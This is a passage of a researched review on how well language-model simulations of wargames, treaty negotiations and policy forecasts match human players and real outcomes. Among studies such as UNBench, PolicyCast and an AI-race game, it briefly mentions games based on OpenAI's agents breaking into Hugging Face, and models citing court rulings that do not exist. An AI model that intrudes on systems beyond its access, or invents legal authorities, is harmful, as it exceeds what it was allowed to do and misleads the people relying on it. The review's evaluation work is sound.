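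$$q = p_{\max} \times \frac{\text{number of Unsafe rounds}}{\text{total number of rounds}}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. With $p_{\max}$ at 60%, a company that wins a nine-round race after six Unsafe choices has a 40% chance of losing everything. A company that finishes behind runs no such risk.

In their first five rounds, 340 people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Seven models each played 60 sets of rounds for comparison. GPT-5.4-nano was closest to the human rate, at 54%, while the other models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

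A clustering program then grouped the 760 sequences by similarity into eleven common patterns, leaving 98 sequences that fitted none. People produced all eleven patterns, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two, which also covered 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's sequences. GPT-5-nano's play fell almost entirely into three patterns. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted no pattern, although its average was almost the same as people's.

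People supplied 340 sequences and each model only 60, so people had more chances to show rare patterns. That doesn't explain why nearly all of a model's play fell into two or three patterns. A more serious objection is that each human sequence came from a different person, while all 60 Claude Opus 5 sequences came from the same model. One person who played 60 times might also look repetitive.

Personas can add variety, and they had a large effect in this game. The researchers told models that a company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 points, depending on the model. Pacifist and sociopath personas had changed nothing in the Stanford study, but an attitude to risk bears directly on the only choice in this race.

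Among people, risk tolerance hardly mattered. Participants took a gambling test before the race, and its correlation with their Unsafe play was only −0.015. Simulated players with bold and cautious personas would therefore vary in a way that real players did not.

The Stanford wargame offers some evidence about whether differences between teams last. Human teams that acted aggressively in the first move did so again in the second 94% of the time. Those that first de-escalated acted aggressively in the second move 65% of the time, a difference of 29 points. The difference was 26 points for GPT-4, but only 13 for GPT-3.5 and 14 for GPT-4o. Simulated teams that began cautiously were thus more likely than human ones to turn aggressive. The human figure of 65% could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%.

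The results from the AI race are exploratory, and it isn't clear how well the seven models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model outside the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. If the seven models made similar mistakes, some of their unusual choices were errors rather than preferences.

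### The reasons players give

Two cabinets can reject the same treaty for different reasons, and a negotiator would need to know which reason to address. Panda and Reddie see players' explanations as part of a wargame's value.

None of the three studies compares people's reasons with models' reasons. Lamparth and colleagues asked every team to describe the outcome it wanted, but their numerical comparison covers only the actions. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* analyses explanations from the models but none from the students. GPT-4o sorted these explanations by type of argument. Stability and de-escalation was the main theme in about 34% to 38% of them, depending on which model gave them. Economic arguments were the main theme in 17% to 21%, and appeals to cooperation in 12% to 16%.

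The researchers' conclusion that models may struggle to represent adversarial thinking is plausible, but the students might have explained their choices in the same way. The labels are also debatable, because the paper's method lists stability and de-escalation as a strategic argument, but the paper later cites de-escalatory arguments as a reason for placing every model on the cooperative side of its chart.

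### Conversation and reaction

Lamparth and colleagues found that people and models differed most clearly in how teams talked. Simulated officials made short statements, rarely disagreed and hardly ever responded to an earlier point except to endorse it. The researchers call this a "farcical harmony". In one GPT-3.5 game, the deputy secretary of defence proposes two orders, four colleagues endorse both in turn, and the chair announces a consensus.

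GPT-4 wrote better discussions, but the officials it simulated still gave way easily. One deputy secretary of state prefers to hold fire at all costs, then concedes in the same speech that this might not be practical. In another game, a military chief wants to let the AI fire on its own but never defends the idea after a colleague urges caution. The simulated teams debated only one subject, the accuracy of the AI weapon, and they did so briefly.

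Stressing in the prompt that players had to reach agreement through discussion made no difference. The researchers expected more capable models to reduce the problem, but newer models may still have it, since characters in the 2026 story replays by Zhang and colleagues also tended to accommodate one another.

The set-up probably contributed to this difference, because one model wrote all six parts in a single text and no official had private information or a separate prompt. Human teams were also smaller, with four or five members on average. Lamparth and colleagues leave open whether models playing one official each would do better. They also don't count the disagreements in the human teams, so the size of the difference is unknown.

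Players can also interact without talking, by reacting to each other's moves. For each group in the AI race, the researchers trained a program to predict the next choice from five facts, such as the company's position in the race and the level of risk. They then measured how much the program relied on each fact, and the table shows the results for the opponent's previous move.

| | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Reliance on the opponent's previous move |
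|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |

GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but its moves seemed to depend little on what its opponent did. Claude Sonnet 5 had a much lower average than people, though its moves seemed to depend on the opponent's last move about as much as theirs did.

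Claude Opus 5's 43% is misleading. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when the risk was high, and it played against a copy of itself, so the opponent's last move mostly reflected the level of risk. The other models also played against copies of themselves, while the people played against other people. A better test would give people and models the same opponent, such as a program with a fixed strategy.

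A tournament that puts people directly against an AI has no published results yet. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that US Marines and others will play wargames involving drone swarms and carrier groups from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. The AI opponent, made by a company called Strategy Robot, uses techniques from game theory. The only language model is in a tool that helps players review their games. The tournament may show who wins, but an AI can win without making the decisions a person would.

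### Odd players and absent leaders

In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that language models will ever play matrix wargames as professionals do. In these games, players argue for what their actions should achieve instead of following detailed rules. Cohen points out that people arrive with grudges against the facilitator and preferences for certain players. They forget things, and even the best-informed expert draws on far less information than a model does. Cohen also argues that people treat survival as the real goal, while a model optimizes its output for the goal it was given.

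People in the simulated AI race behaved in more varied ways than any single model, and human teams in the Stanford wargame argued more than the models did. Lamparth and colleagues also cite historical research which found that early American attempts to replace wargame players with computer models made play more "rational" but led to more use of nuclear weapons.

But human players are not real leaders either. A colonel's grudge against a facilitator exists only in the room where they are playing, and it reveals nothing about whom a president resents. The players also know that nobody will die if they get it wrong. A matched comparison therefore measures only part of the error that matters:

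$$\text{model} - \text{leader} = (\text{model} - \text{player}) + (\text{player} - \text{leader})$$

In the invented example, the model chose an action 80% of the time and the human teams chose it 50% of the time. If real officials would choose it 75% of the time, the model is closer to them than the human teams are. The model is much further off than the teams if officials would choose it 40% of the time. None of the three studies measures how much the human teams' choices differ from those of real officials.

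Cohen's objection is strongest when organisers want to learn how a group reaches a decision. Resentment, loyalty and poor memory affect real cabinets as well as human players, even if the particular grudges differ. A designer could delete parts of a model's history to imitate forgetting, but Cohen notes that the pattern of what people forget is unclear.

The objection is weaker for predicting what one foreign leader will do, because the value of a human player depends on the role. A retired American official playing a deputy secretary of state may have sat in similar meetings, but the same official playing China's president has to rely mostly on outsiders' accounts, much as a model does. In the water negotiation, former safety staff would be a good benchmark for the model playing the head of safety but a much poorer one for the model playing the prime minister.

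## How good are the policy documents and forecasts?

The invented water negotiation produced a clause that bars the company from releasing its model until the national testing institute confirms that the model's safeguards block the attack. Is the clause well drafted? Would the real company, government and campaign groups sign it? If they did, would it protect the water supply?

The clause could do well on any one of these questions and badly on the other two. It is short and clear, but "block the attack" leaves open whether one successful attack in a thousand attempts counts as a failure. Lawyers and engineers can judge the drafting by reading the text, ideally next to a clause that people wrote and without knowing which is which. Whether the parties would sign depends on facts outside the text, such as a competitor's release date. The best evidence on whether they would sign is a record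 of correctly predicting what similar parties did with earlier drafts.

Whether the clause would work depends on what happens after they sign. An institute with two testers might miss a fault in a model. The organisers could find out by giving the institute a model with a known fault or by studying a country that already has such a rule, but asking the personas would not tell them.

### Model-written treaties

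In 2025 two international lawyers asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to draft a treaty that the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China could all sign to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. ChatGPT's draft defined AI and automated decision-making, banned AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons and kept it out of the command infrastructure. States could still use AI for logistics, to advise human decision-makers within limits, and in early-warning systems separate from the command system. To check compliance, the draft proposed annual reports, inspections by independent experts and a verification mechanism under the UN.

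The lawyers called ChatGPT's work a very credible first draft that contained nearly everything they would have expected. ChatGPT wrote it in about fifteen seconds, a job that would have taken them days. It also gave them eight arguments to use with China. When they asked how the United States could show that it wouldn't cheat, its suggestions included writing the ban into American law.

They then asked ChatGPT for an extradition treaty between the United States and China, which have none. Most of the text was standard, but it included two grounds for refusing a request that are unusual in American treaties: capital punishment, and an intent to punish someone for their race, religion, nationality, gender or political opinion. The lawyers thought it would be sensible for the United States to include both. When they asked about the second, ChatGPT pointed to political persecution in China. That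 is a good reason for an American negotiator to want the clause, but it would likely make a Chinese negotiator resist it. China might still accept the clause, since the UN's model extradition treaty has similar wording, but the exercise didn't test that.

These are the opinions of two experts who wrote the prompts, knew that a model had written the drafts, and had no human draft for comparison. They had more trouble when they used the models for legal research. ChatGPT wrote that Australia had objected to Peru's claim to a 200-nautical-mile territorial sea, then wrote that it had no evidence of an objection. Meta's chatbot cited an International Court of Justice ruling that does not exist. A model can therefore draft a clause that looks sound but rests on a mistake about existing law, as ChatGPT did with its "Scientific Safety Zone" in the Arctic wargame.

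### Comparisons with human writing

Nobody appears to have published a blind comparison of simulation-written treaties or company safety rules with human-written ones. The closest evidence comes from more routine documents.

*Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026) compared human-written plans with plans by a GPT model and a Llama model. Researchers use these plans to tell the US National Institutes of Health how they will handle their data. The 21 evaluators rated the GPT plans significantly higher than the human ones, and only three recognised them as machine-written. They rated the Llama plans about the same as the human ones, and 15 recognised them as machine-written. In all three versions, the evaluators most often flagged poor clarity and missing content. Data plans suit a model well because they cover predictable topics and there is no opponent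 who wants a different plan.

In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) removed the policy recommendations from ten papers on Chinese social security and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write new ones from what was left. Experts then compared these with the originals. The models were good at systematic policy design but had significant trouble with complex social dynamics, competing interests and financial risk. DeepSeek-R1 did better than GPT-4o on every dimension. Both models are old now, but the weaknesses matter here because a negotiated document is largely about competing interests. The models also had the researchers' findings to work from, so the test didn't measure whether they could work out what the problem was.

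Results for shorter texts are mixed. Spill's *Eventually the steam drill always wins* describes a study in which sixteen professors of contract law wrote answers to questions that students might ask. In 2,918 anonymised comparisons, the professors preferred models' answers to their colleagues' about 75% of the time. But *Man vs. machine* (Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2026) found, in an experiment across eleven countries, that people who use research rated blogs by AI slightly lower than those by humans.

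Ratings like these also depend on what the judges look for. *Sci2Pol* (2025) has a model grade policy briefs, which summarise research for policymakers, from 0 to 5 on four qualities: depth, freedom from unsupported claims, readability, and concrete advice. These standards are sensible for a brief, but none of them covers whether the people who would have to follow the advice would agree to it. A draft treaty could therefore get the top score on all four even if no government would sign it.

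The time saved is also smaller when people do part of the work. PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports but who won* (2025) describes a British test in which an evidence review took 90.5 hours with AI and 117.75 without it. Analysis took less than half as long with AI, but choosing which studies to include took longer.

### Votes in the Security Council

Researchers need drafts with known outcomes to test whether a model can predict what parties will accept. The UN Security Council has a long public record of such drafts. A resolution passes if at least nine of the fifteen members vote for it and none of the five permanent members votes against it. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Council's records from 1994 to 2024 to build UNBench, a set of four tasks.

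| Task | Records | GPT-4o's score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the country that co-wrote a draft, from two or from five | 1,300 drafts | 73% or 46% | 50% or 20% |
| Predict a member's vote: for, against or abstain | 17,430 votes | 68% | 33% |
| Predict whether the Council adopts a draft | 1,978 drafts | 82% | 50% |
| Write a member's statement about the vote | 7,394 statements | 0.62 | – |

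The scores for votes and adoption are balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on each possible answer. (The paper's main table swaps these two scores. The scores here follow the appendix, which fits a three-way vote better.) The score for statements measures how close in meaning the model's statement is to the real one, where 1 is identical.

Balanced accuracy is needed because about 98% of the votes in the collection were in favour, and the Council adopted 95% of the drafts. GPT-4o's ordinary accuracy on votes was 92%, but always answering "in favour" would have scored about 98% if the test votes had the same mix as the whole collection.

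GPT-4o was more useful for predicting whether a draft would be adopted. A diplomat would most want to know in advance which drafts will fail. The figures in the appendix imply that GPT-4o caught about two-thirds of the drafts that failed, and that about 70% of its predictions of failure were correct.

But GPT-4o may have memorised some of the answers, because the votes are public and newspapers reported many of them. Liang and colleagues checked this by comparing records from before and after October 2023, when the model's training data ended. Its balanced accuracy on votes was 0.675 for the older records and 0.528 for the newer ones, as one would expect if it had memorised some older votes.

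The evidence for memorisation is weaker than that drop suggests. The whole collection has only 16 votes against a draft, and the researchers put about half of them in the test. A third of the vote score therefore rests on roughly eight votes, split between the two periods, and one vote could move either period's score by several points. The adoption score rose slightly, from 0.816 for older drafts to 0.828 for newer ones. Telling GPT-4o the dates raised its overall adoption score from 0.823 to 0.888. The dates could have helped it take account of the politics of the time, or recall what happened.

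In the statement task, the model has access to every country's vote and the earlier speeches, so it has to explain a known position rather than predict one. A high similarity score also doesn't guarantee that the model gave the right reasons, because speeches for and against the same resolution share much of their vocabulary.

Even a perfect score on UNBench would be weak evidence about a newly simulated treaty, because the treaty would not have gone through the process that real drafts do. Security Council members negotiate privately before a vote, and sponsors can revise or drop a draft that looks likely to fail.

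### How PolicyCast keeps score

PolicyCast, the collection of AI policies and expert analyses that Le and colleagues published in September 2026, is the closest test to the documents discussed here. It contains 1,260 policies, including bills, regulations, executive orders and national strategies, and 711 analyses from law firms, think tanks, news outlets and others. A model gets a policy's title and a short summary, from which the researchers have removed phrases such as "signed into law". In some tests it also gets descriptions of the parties or a list of earlier events. The researchers use evidence from after the decision only to mark the answers.

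The model predicts passage, the affected parties, and benefit or harm to each. The researchers score the choice of affected parties with a measure called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a bill affects 5 of 34 kinds of organisation, and a model names 8, of which 4 are correct. Its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is 4/8, or 0.5. Its recall, the share of the affected kinds it found, is 4/5, or 0.8. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.62. A model that named all 34 would have perfect recall but very low precision, so its F1 score would be only about 0.26.

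The researchers score predictions of whether a bill benefits or harms an organisation with macro-F1, the average of the separate F1 scores for "benefit" and "harm". If a bill helps six organisations and harms four, a model that always predicts "benefit" is right 60% of the time. But its F1 is 0.75 for benefit and 0 for harm, so its macro-F1 is only 0.375.

Where a bill was introduced strongly predicted whether it would pass. Of 558 AI bills in the US Congress, only 14 became law. On a test of 99 bills from several jurisdictions, a rule that checked only whether a bill was from the US Congress had a balanced accuracy of 0.86, while a model that read the bill's text scored 0.80. Giving the model a list of earlier events raised its score to 0.89, but its lead over the simple rule amounts to only two to four bills. Hindsight may also have influenced the choice of events, since many came from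 analyses published after the bill's date.

A group of eight agents that discussed the bills for three rounds scored 0.96. But 64% of the bills date from before the models finished training, so their training data may have included some of the outcomes.

### Separate personas did worse than a single analyst

PolicyCast also tests the basic idea behind these simulations, that giving each party its own agent improves the results. It compares three versions on 153 policies from 2024 onward. In the first, a single prompt asked a "neutral policy analyst" about all the parties together. In the second, a separate agent answered for each party. In the third, those agents could also read one another's answers and revise their own once.

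| | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is affected (F1)** | | | |
| One prompt | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Separate agents | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Separate agents, after one revision | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| **Benefit or harm (macro-F1)** | | | |
| One prompt | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Separate agents | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Separate agents, after one revision | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

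The single prompt scored higher than the separate agents in every comparison. On benefit or harm, it led by 0.07 to 0.12 before the agents revised their answers, and revising changed their scores by at most 0.02. The separate agents did especially badly at recognising whether a policy affected them. About 14% of the possible pairs of policy and party were real matches, so a model could have scored about 0.25 by saying that every policy affects everyone.

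Le and colleagues think the single prompt works better because the model can compare the parties. That is plausible, but the single prompt also asked for neutral analysis, while the separate agents had to reason only from their own interests. The correct answers came from published analyses, so asking for an analyst's view may have given the single prompt an advantage. A fairer test would ask a neutral analyst about one party at a time, which would show how much of the gap comes from splitting up the work and how much from the role-play.

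More detailed personas had mixed effects. When the researchers added what each party does, wants and fears, DeepSeek-V3's score on benefit or harm fell from 0.61 to 0.45 with separate agents. GPT-3.5 improved, and so did Qwen when its agents worked separately. The paper doesn't explain DeepSeek's fall, but the listed fears may have led its agents to find harm too often.

Sixteen examples of earlier policies, each with a party and the correct answer, raised the score more reliably, in eight of nine combinations of model and method. They brought DeepSeek's agents with rich profiles up to 0.72. To improve forecasts, an organiser would probably do better to collect past cases than to write longer profiles.

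Further training also helped. Le and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on policies from before 2024 and tested it on 12 broad categories of stakeholder. It scored 0.85 on benefit or harm, compared with 0.67 for the best larger model without such training. Some of this gain may come from the model learning how the answers were produced, because software generated part of both the training and the test answers. On a test with named organisations and answers researched by a person, training raised the score only from 0.61 to 0.69.

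The answer key also limits the other results. For the comparison between one prompt and separate agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the correct answers from the published analyses, and the researchers didn't measure how accurately it did this. They had two people label 90 cases from the researched set, and the two agreed on 72%. In all these tests, the right answer about benefit or harm is mostly an expert's or a researcher's judgement, not a measurement of what happened to the party.

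The models are also well behind those of late 2026, which might play separate parties much better. Testing newer models on the same policies would create a different problem, because their training data probably includes the outcomes. Even GPT-3.5, whose training data supposedly ended in September 2021, included the right details in its answers to four of six questions about events from 2023 onward.

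### What an accepted proposal means

Le and colleagues tested whether arguments persuade agents in simulated negotiations, as the transcripts suggest. They used 121 proposals that agents had accepted in earlier runs. They returned each receiving agent, played by DeepSeek-V3, to the moment before it replied, then changed what it saw. Another model judged whether the agent took the proposed action.

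| What the agent saw | Took the action |
|---|---|
| No proposal | 7 of 121 (5.8%) |
| The partner's full pitch | 43 of 121 (35.5%) |
| The action named as an option, with no argument | 49 of 121 (40.5%) |

The pitch made the action six times as common, but naming the action without arguing for it worked at least as well, and the difference between the two could easily be chance. The agents seem to have taken the action because someone had mentioned it, and the arguments had no detectable additional effect.

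People also choose options more often once they have heard of them. Because of this effect, if a persona of China accepts an inspection clause after a long speech by the American persona, the speech may have been irrelevant, and the model might have accepted a quite different clause just as easily. In the water negotiation, the control agent chose three changes to put to the parties, and that choice may have shaped the final text more than anything the parties said about the changes. The experiment used one model and only proposals that agents had already accepted, so it can't show whether a good argument would persuade a party that had refused.

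Instructions can also affect which parties form coalitions. In a simulation of the American controls on chip exports that began in 2022, agents running on DeepSeek-V3 formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese parties. With an instruction in the prompt to include a partner from the opposing side, 37 of 72 coalitions did so, and 23 of those included both governments. Each version ran only once, but the difference is large. Someone who saw only the second set of results might conclude that the two governments had found common ground.

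A simulation can identify the right parties to a deal but get their relationship wrong. Agents playing NVIDIA and Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other for a 2024 American government programme to give researchers computing power. In reality, the two companies had contributed to the programme separately, with $30 million from NVIDIA and $20 million from Microsoft.

Whether a simulation reaches agreement can depend on how the agents keep notes. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had five agents bargain for up to fifteen turns over limits on bank trading or emergency electricity cuts. An authority would decide whatever they left unresolved. Without structured notes, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement, whether or not the models could use extra reasoning before they answered.

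The agents then had to keep a short private record of their own concessions, the other side's concessions and the open issues. With these notes, agents based on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached agreement in 43 of 45 runs, and those based on GPT-4.1 did so in 32 of 45. Giving agents the same notes ready-made did not change the results.

Neither pattern looks like real bargaining. When a US agency brings affected parties together to negotiate a rule, they reach full consensus roughly a third of the time. The comparison is loose because Andric's scenarios are invented and his program counted a run as a compromise if at least two parties kept making concessions near the end, even without a text that everyone had accepted. But giving the same models a notebook took them from almost never agreeing to usually agreeing, and the agents that Anthis and colleagues built to represent members of the public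 agreed at the first opportunity. A deal in 90% of runs is therefore very weak evidence about whether the real parties would agree.

### Would the policy work?

*Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) was an early attempt to test a policy's effects with a language model. It used GPT-4 to write short stories set in the United States in 2029, each about a harm that AI might do through the news media. GPT-4 then rewrote each story as if Article 50 of the EU's AI Act were in force. That article requires transparency about AI, such as labels on some AI-generated content. The researchers removed stories that didn't show the intended harm, and 234 people rated the remaining 117 pairs.

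The harm in the original stories had an average severity of 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the rewritten stories averaged 0.38 lower. People saw clear improvements in stories about jobs and politics, but no significant change in stories about security or social divisions. These differences could help a policymaker notice that a labelling law does little about hacking.

The ratings can't show that labels would work, because the stories GPT-4 wrote already specified whether they did. In one story, a reader named Mary is trapped in a stream of partisan news. In the rewritten version, she sees that articles are labeled "AI-generated", begins to question them and looks for opposing views by human writers. Raters correctly found this version much less severe, since Mary noticed the label and acted on it. But real readers may ignore the label, and publishers may leave it off.

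*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, by the same three researchers and a colleague, extends the method to combinations of measures. Members of the public had suggested the measures, 31 of them for political manipulation alone, which gives more than two billion possible combinations. No survey could cover that many, so the researchers had a model, o3-mini, rate the rewritten stories in place of people. Its ratings followed people's average ratings fairly well, with correlations of 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for the number of people affected. A search program then looked for combinations with a high score:

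$$F = \alpha M - \beta C + \gamma D$$

Here $M$ is how much less harmful the rewritten stories seem, $C$ is the experts' estimate of the measures' cost, and $D$ is how much the public wants the measures. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each term counts.

The program's recommendations depended largely on the choice of weights. With equal weights, it usually recommended only one or two measures, such as making technology companies open about how they collect and use data. When only harm counted, it recommended eleven on average. The search also favours lucky results, because it keeps the combinations of measures that score best, and some of those will have scored well only because the language model's story happened to end well.

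The experts played a small but important role in the method. They rated each measure's cost and marked those that were legally or technically impossible, such as a government ban on using AI to misrepresent facts. The model readily wrote stories in which such measures succeeded, and when the researchers left cost out of the formula, 67% of runs recommended at least one impossible measure.

The researchers say they measure "perceived harm mitigation, not actual harm mitigation", and they recommend using the method to choose which policies to evaluate properly. RAND's drafting loop needs the same follow-up because it also uses a model to judge whether each revision is an improvement. For a labelling law, the evaluation could start by showing real readers labelled and unlabelled articles and recording what they believe afterwards.

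## What should be checked before anyone relies on a result?

AI researchers Glenn Matlin and Mark Riedl argued in 2026 that no wargame run by language models should inform policy without an auditable safety case. Both had worked on *Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames* (2025), a review of 100 studies of AI in wargames.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. The aerospace, nuclear and car industries have long used safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them.

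The main danger of a simulation is that someone makes a bad decision because of a misleading result. In the invented water negotiation, one claim might be that the coalition rejects automatic release however the designer words its persona. The evidence might be transcripts from 60 runs with six wordings. The researchers would then have to argue that six wordings are enough and that the real campaign groups would behave like the persona. The case is auditable if an outsider can trace each claim to the records and check it.

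Traditional safety cases assume a stable design with known ways of failing, but language models have neither. If a provider updates the model, the 60 transcripts are from a system that is no longer in use. A safety case for a simulation therefore has to specify the exact model version and expire when that version changes.

Someone who didn't write the safety case also needs to review it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI developers of replacing established safety methods in defence with ill-defined ones, and "safety case" could easily become another ill-defined term. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, wants the US Department of War to set up a centre for crisis simulation. The seven tasks it lists for the centre include spreading the use of AI and defining measures of effectiveness, but not outside review of individual games.

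### Five failure modes

Matlin and Riedl name five failure modes: decision laundering, adjudication opacity, role collapse, escalation through adjudication, and failure of strategic imagination. Other people's simulations provide likely examples of most of them.

Decision laundering means presenting a choice that people made as something the simulation found. Officials who already wanted the 60-day release clause could give the prime minister's score double weight, then tell parliament that a simulated negotiation had produced the clause. Requiring a person to approve the result may not help. Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a contributor's commentary, points to lawyers at the firm Sullivan & Cromwell who filed briefs citing cases that an AI had made up, presumably after someone had approved the briefs.

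Adjudication opacity means that nobody can tell why the adjudicator ruled as it did, or whether it would rule the same way again. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how repeatable the rulings were, using 378 player actions from nine games about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In these games, a player states an action's odds of success, the adjudicator turns them into a target number, and a 20-sided die decides the outcome. Epstein kept the actions and die rolls fixed and changed only how the adjudicator set the target.

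When the adjudicator model could adjust a number from the rulebook, rerunning it on the same actions changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes. When it chose the number itself, rerunning it changed 14% to 16%, or more than 50 of the 378. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised that share by only about three percentage points, so the adjudicator's instructions mattered more than the choice between these two models. Most simulations described so far let the adjudicator rule freely.

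Totals can hide changed rulings. A panel of four model judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8, because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed in every rerun. Epstein measured how much rulings vary, not which ones are right. His players also followed a script, so the effect of a changed ruling on later moves is unknown.

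Part of the remedy is to have ordinary code track what happens. In the text-adventure game in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), one model translates the player's words into a permitted operation, code changes the game world, and a second model narrates the change, which it may embellish but not add to. The program logs the player's words, the proposed operation and the one it accepted. A treaty negotiation has too many possible moves to list in full, but code could still record who signed what, which would have stopped the control agent from inventing the coalition's warm welcome.

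Role collapse occurs when a model stops playing its assigned party and returns to its usual behaviour. This probably happened in the wargame by Lamparth and colleagues, where the "strict pacifists" and "aggressive sociopaths" chose much the same actions.

Escalation through adjudication happens when the referee makes a crisis worse than the players' choices would have. Two of the three strategic nuclear wars in Payne's games began when the accident rule escalated a lesser attack that GPT-5.2 had chosen, so a reader who saw only the endings would blame the simulated leaders.

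Failure of strategic imagination means the players miss options a capable leader might find. The models in Payne's games never made a concession, but this may be because the scoring punished conceding, not because the models failed to consider it. A fairer test would let two leaders win by trading concessions.

### Is the demand too strict?

Human wargames rarely meet such a standard. League and Dawson write in War on the Rocks that most of the supposedly analytic wargames they reviewed lacked adequate statistics and control runs. In *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, the American think tank CSIS calls modern US government games expensive and opaque. It seems unfair to let officials learn from those games but bar them from learning anything from a model.

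A small number of runs is easier to excuse in a human game, where each run needs a room full of officials. Simulations with models are easier to repeat, so their organisers have less reason to skip the checks. People who took part in a human game also know how limited its evidence was, but a minister who receives a polished report on 500 simulated negotiations may not realise how weak the evidence is.

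How much evidence is needed also depends on the claim. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* sets the lightest requirements for exploratory work, heavier ones for explaining why something happens, and the heaviest for evaluating a policy. Even exploratory work should show that a pattern doesn't depend on a single prompt, random run or model.

A simulation used only for brainstorming doesn't need a full safety case, because people can judge its ideas on their merits. The organisers do need to discard its account of how each group would respond to those ideas. They can suggest considering a 30-day deadline without validating the simulation, but a claim that campaign groups would accept the deadline is a forecast and needs validation.

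Training needs somewhat more checking, because players can learn the wrong lesson. Wolfe's attachés practised against a simulated Russia that never used private contacts between leaders. An officer who played often might come to expect the same of Russia in a real crisis. Having the facilitator read out a short list of the simulation's known faults at the debriefing would correct much of this with little effort.

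Matlin and Riedl's rule is sound when someone cites a result as evidence about what real parties will do or whether a policy will work. But taken literally, "inform policy" would also cover a list of ideas, and the rule is too strict for that.

### Most validation has been weak

Researchers have often judged simulations by whether they seem right. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that used several interacting language-model agents to represent human behaviour. Fifteen relied only on subjective validation, such as asking people or another language model whether the behaviour looked believable, or noting without measurement that it resembled a known social pattern.

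The other studies used at least some objective check, such as a statistical comparison with human data. One simulation of Reddit reproduced the herd effect, in which an early like or dislike leads others to follow. It would probably have passed as believable, but a comparison with real users showed that the simulated users followed the herd more than real ones did.

Objective checks can mislead too. In WarAgent, a simulation of historical wars, researchers compared the simulated alliances and declarations of war with what happened. But Larooij and Törnberg warn that models may reproduce historical events from their training text, so a good match could reflect memorization rather than understanding.

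One literature review concludes that even the most rigorous studies it covered didn't adequately establish operational validity, which means being accurate enough for the intended purpose. Its search ended in March 2025, so it misses PolicyCast and most of the other work described here. The newer studies test their models more rigorously, but few test whether a simulation is accurate enough for what a government would use it for.

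### A simulation that changed a university's plans

The best-documented case of practical use comes from emergency planning. Li, Das and Shirado, at Carnegie Mellon University, spent 16 months with five of the university's preparedness and communications staff, as they describe in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*

The researchers' first simulation had 100 agents spreading rumours online during a lockdown. The staff thought the subject important but saw no way to check the results, because much of the real conversation would happen in private channels. The researchers then switched to simulating an evacuation of the stadium at the annual graduation ceremony, which everyone could watch.

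The next version, with 500 simulated students, looked wrong to the staff, and their objections were useful. One of them asked about people with disabilities, who would head for an exit with a ramp, which nobody had mentioned in the earlier interviews. The researchers added aisles, bottlenecks, volunteers and slower walkers, and raised the number of agents to 3,000. The staff then used recordings of the simulation to train volunteers for the May 2025 ceremony.

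At the ceremony, the researchers found that more than half of the attendees were family and friends, and that students looking for their families caused the worst congestion. The staff had found the simulation convincing enough for training, even though it included only students and so left out the main cause of the crowding.

The final version had about 13,000 agents, including families. GPT-4.1 generated their decisions and messages, while ordinary code moved them around the stadium. In a routine exit, the simulated crowd left in about 20 minutes, which matched what staff were used to. In a simulated storm, opening an unused exit cut the time to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%, while moving the volunteers made little difference.

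The staff adopted new guidance for volunteers on directing both nearby and distant groups, and separate procedures for different kinds of emergency. The extra exit went to a feasibility review.

The simulation was useful to people who ran the event, could see when the model was wrong and had the authority to change the procedures. It was less useful for bomb threats, where the police take command. The researchers say national security strategy often lacks both an observable routine and a single team in control. A treaty negotiation has the same problem.

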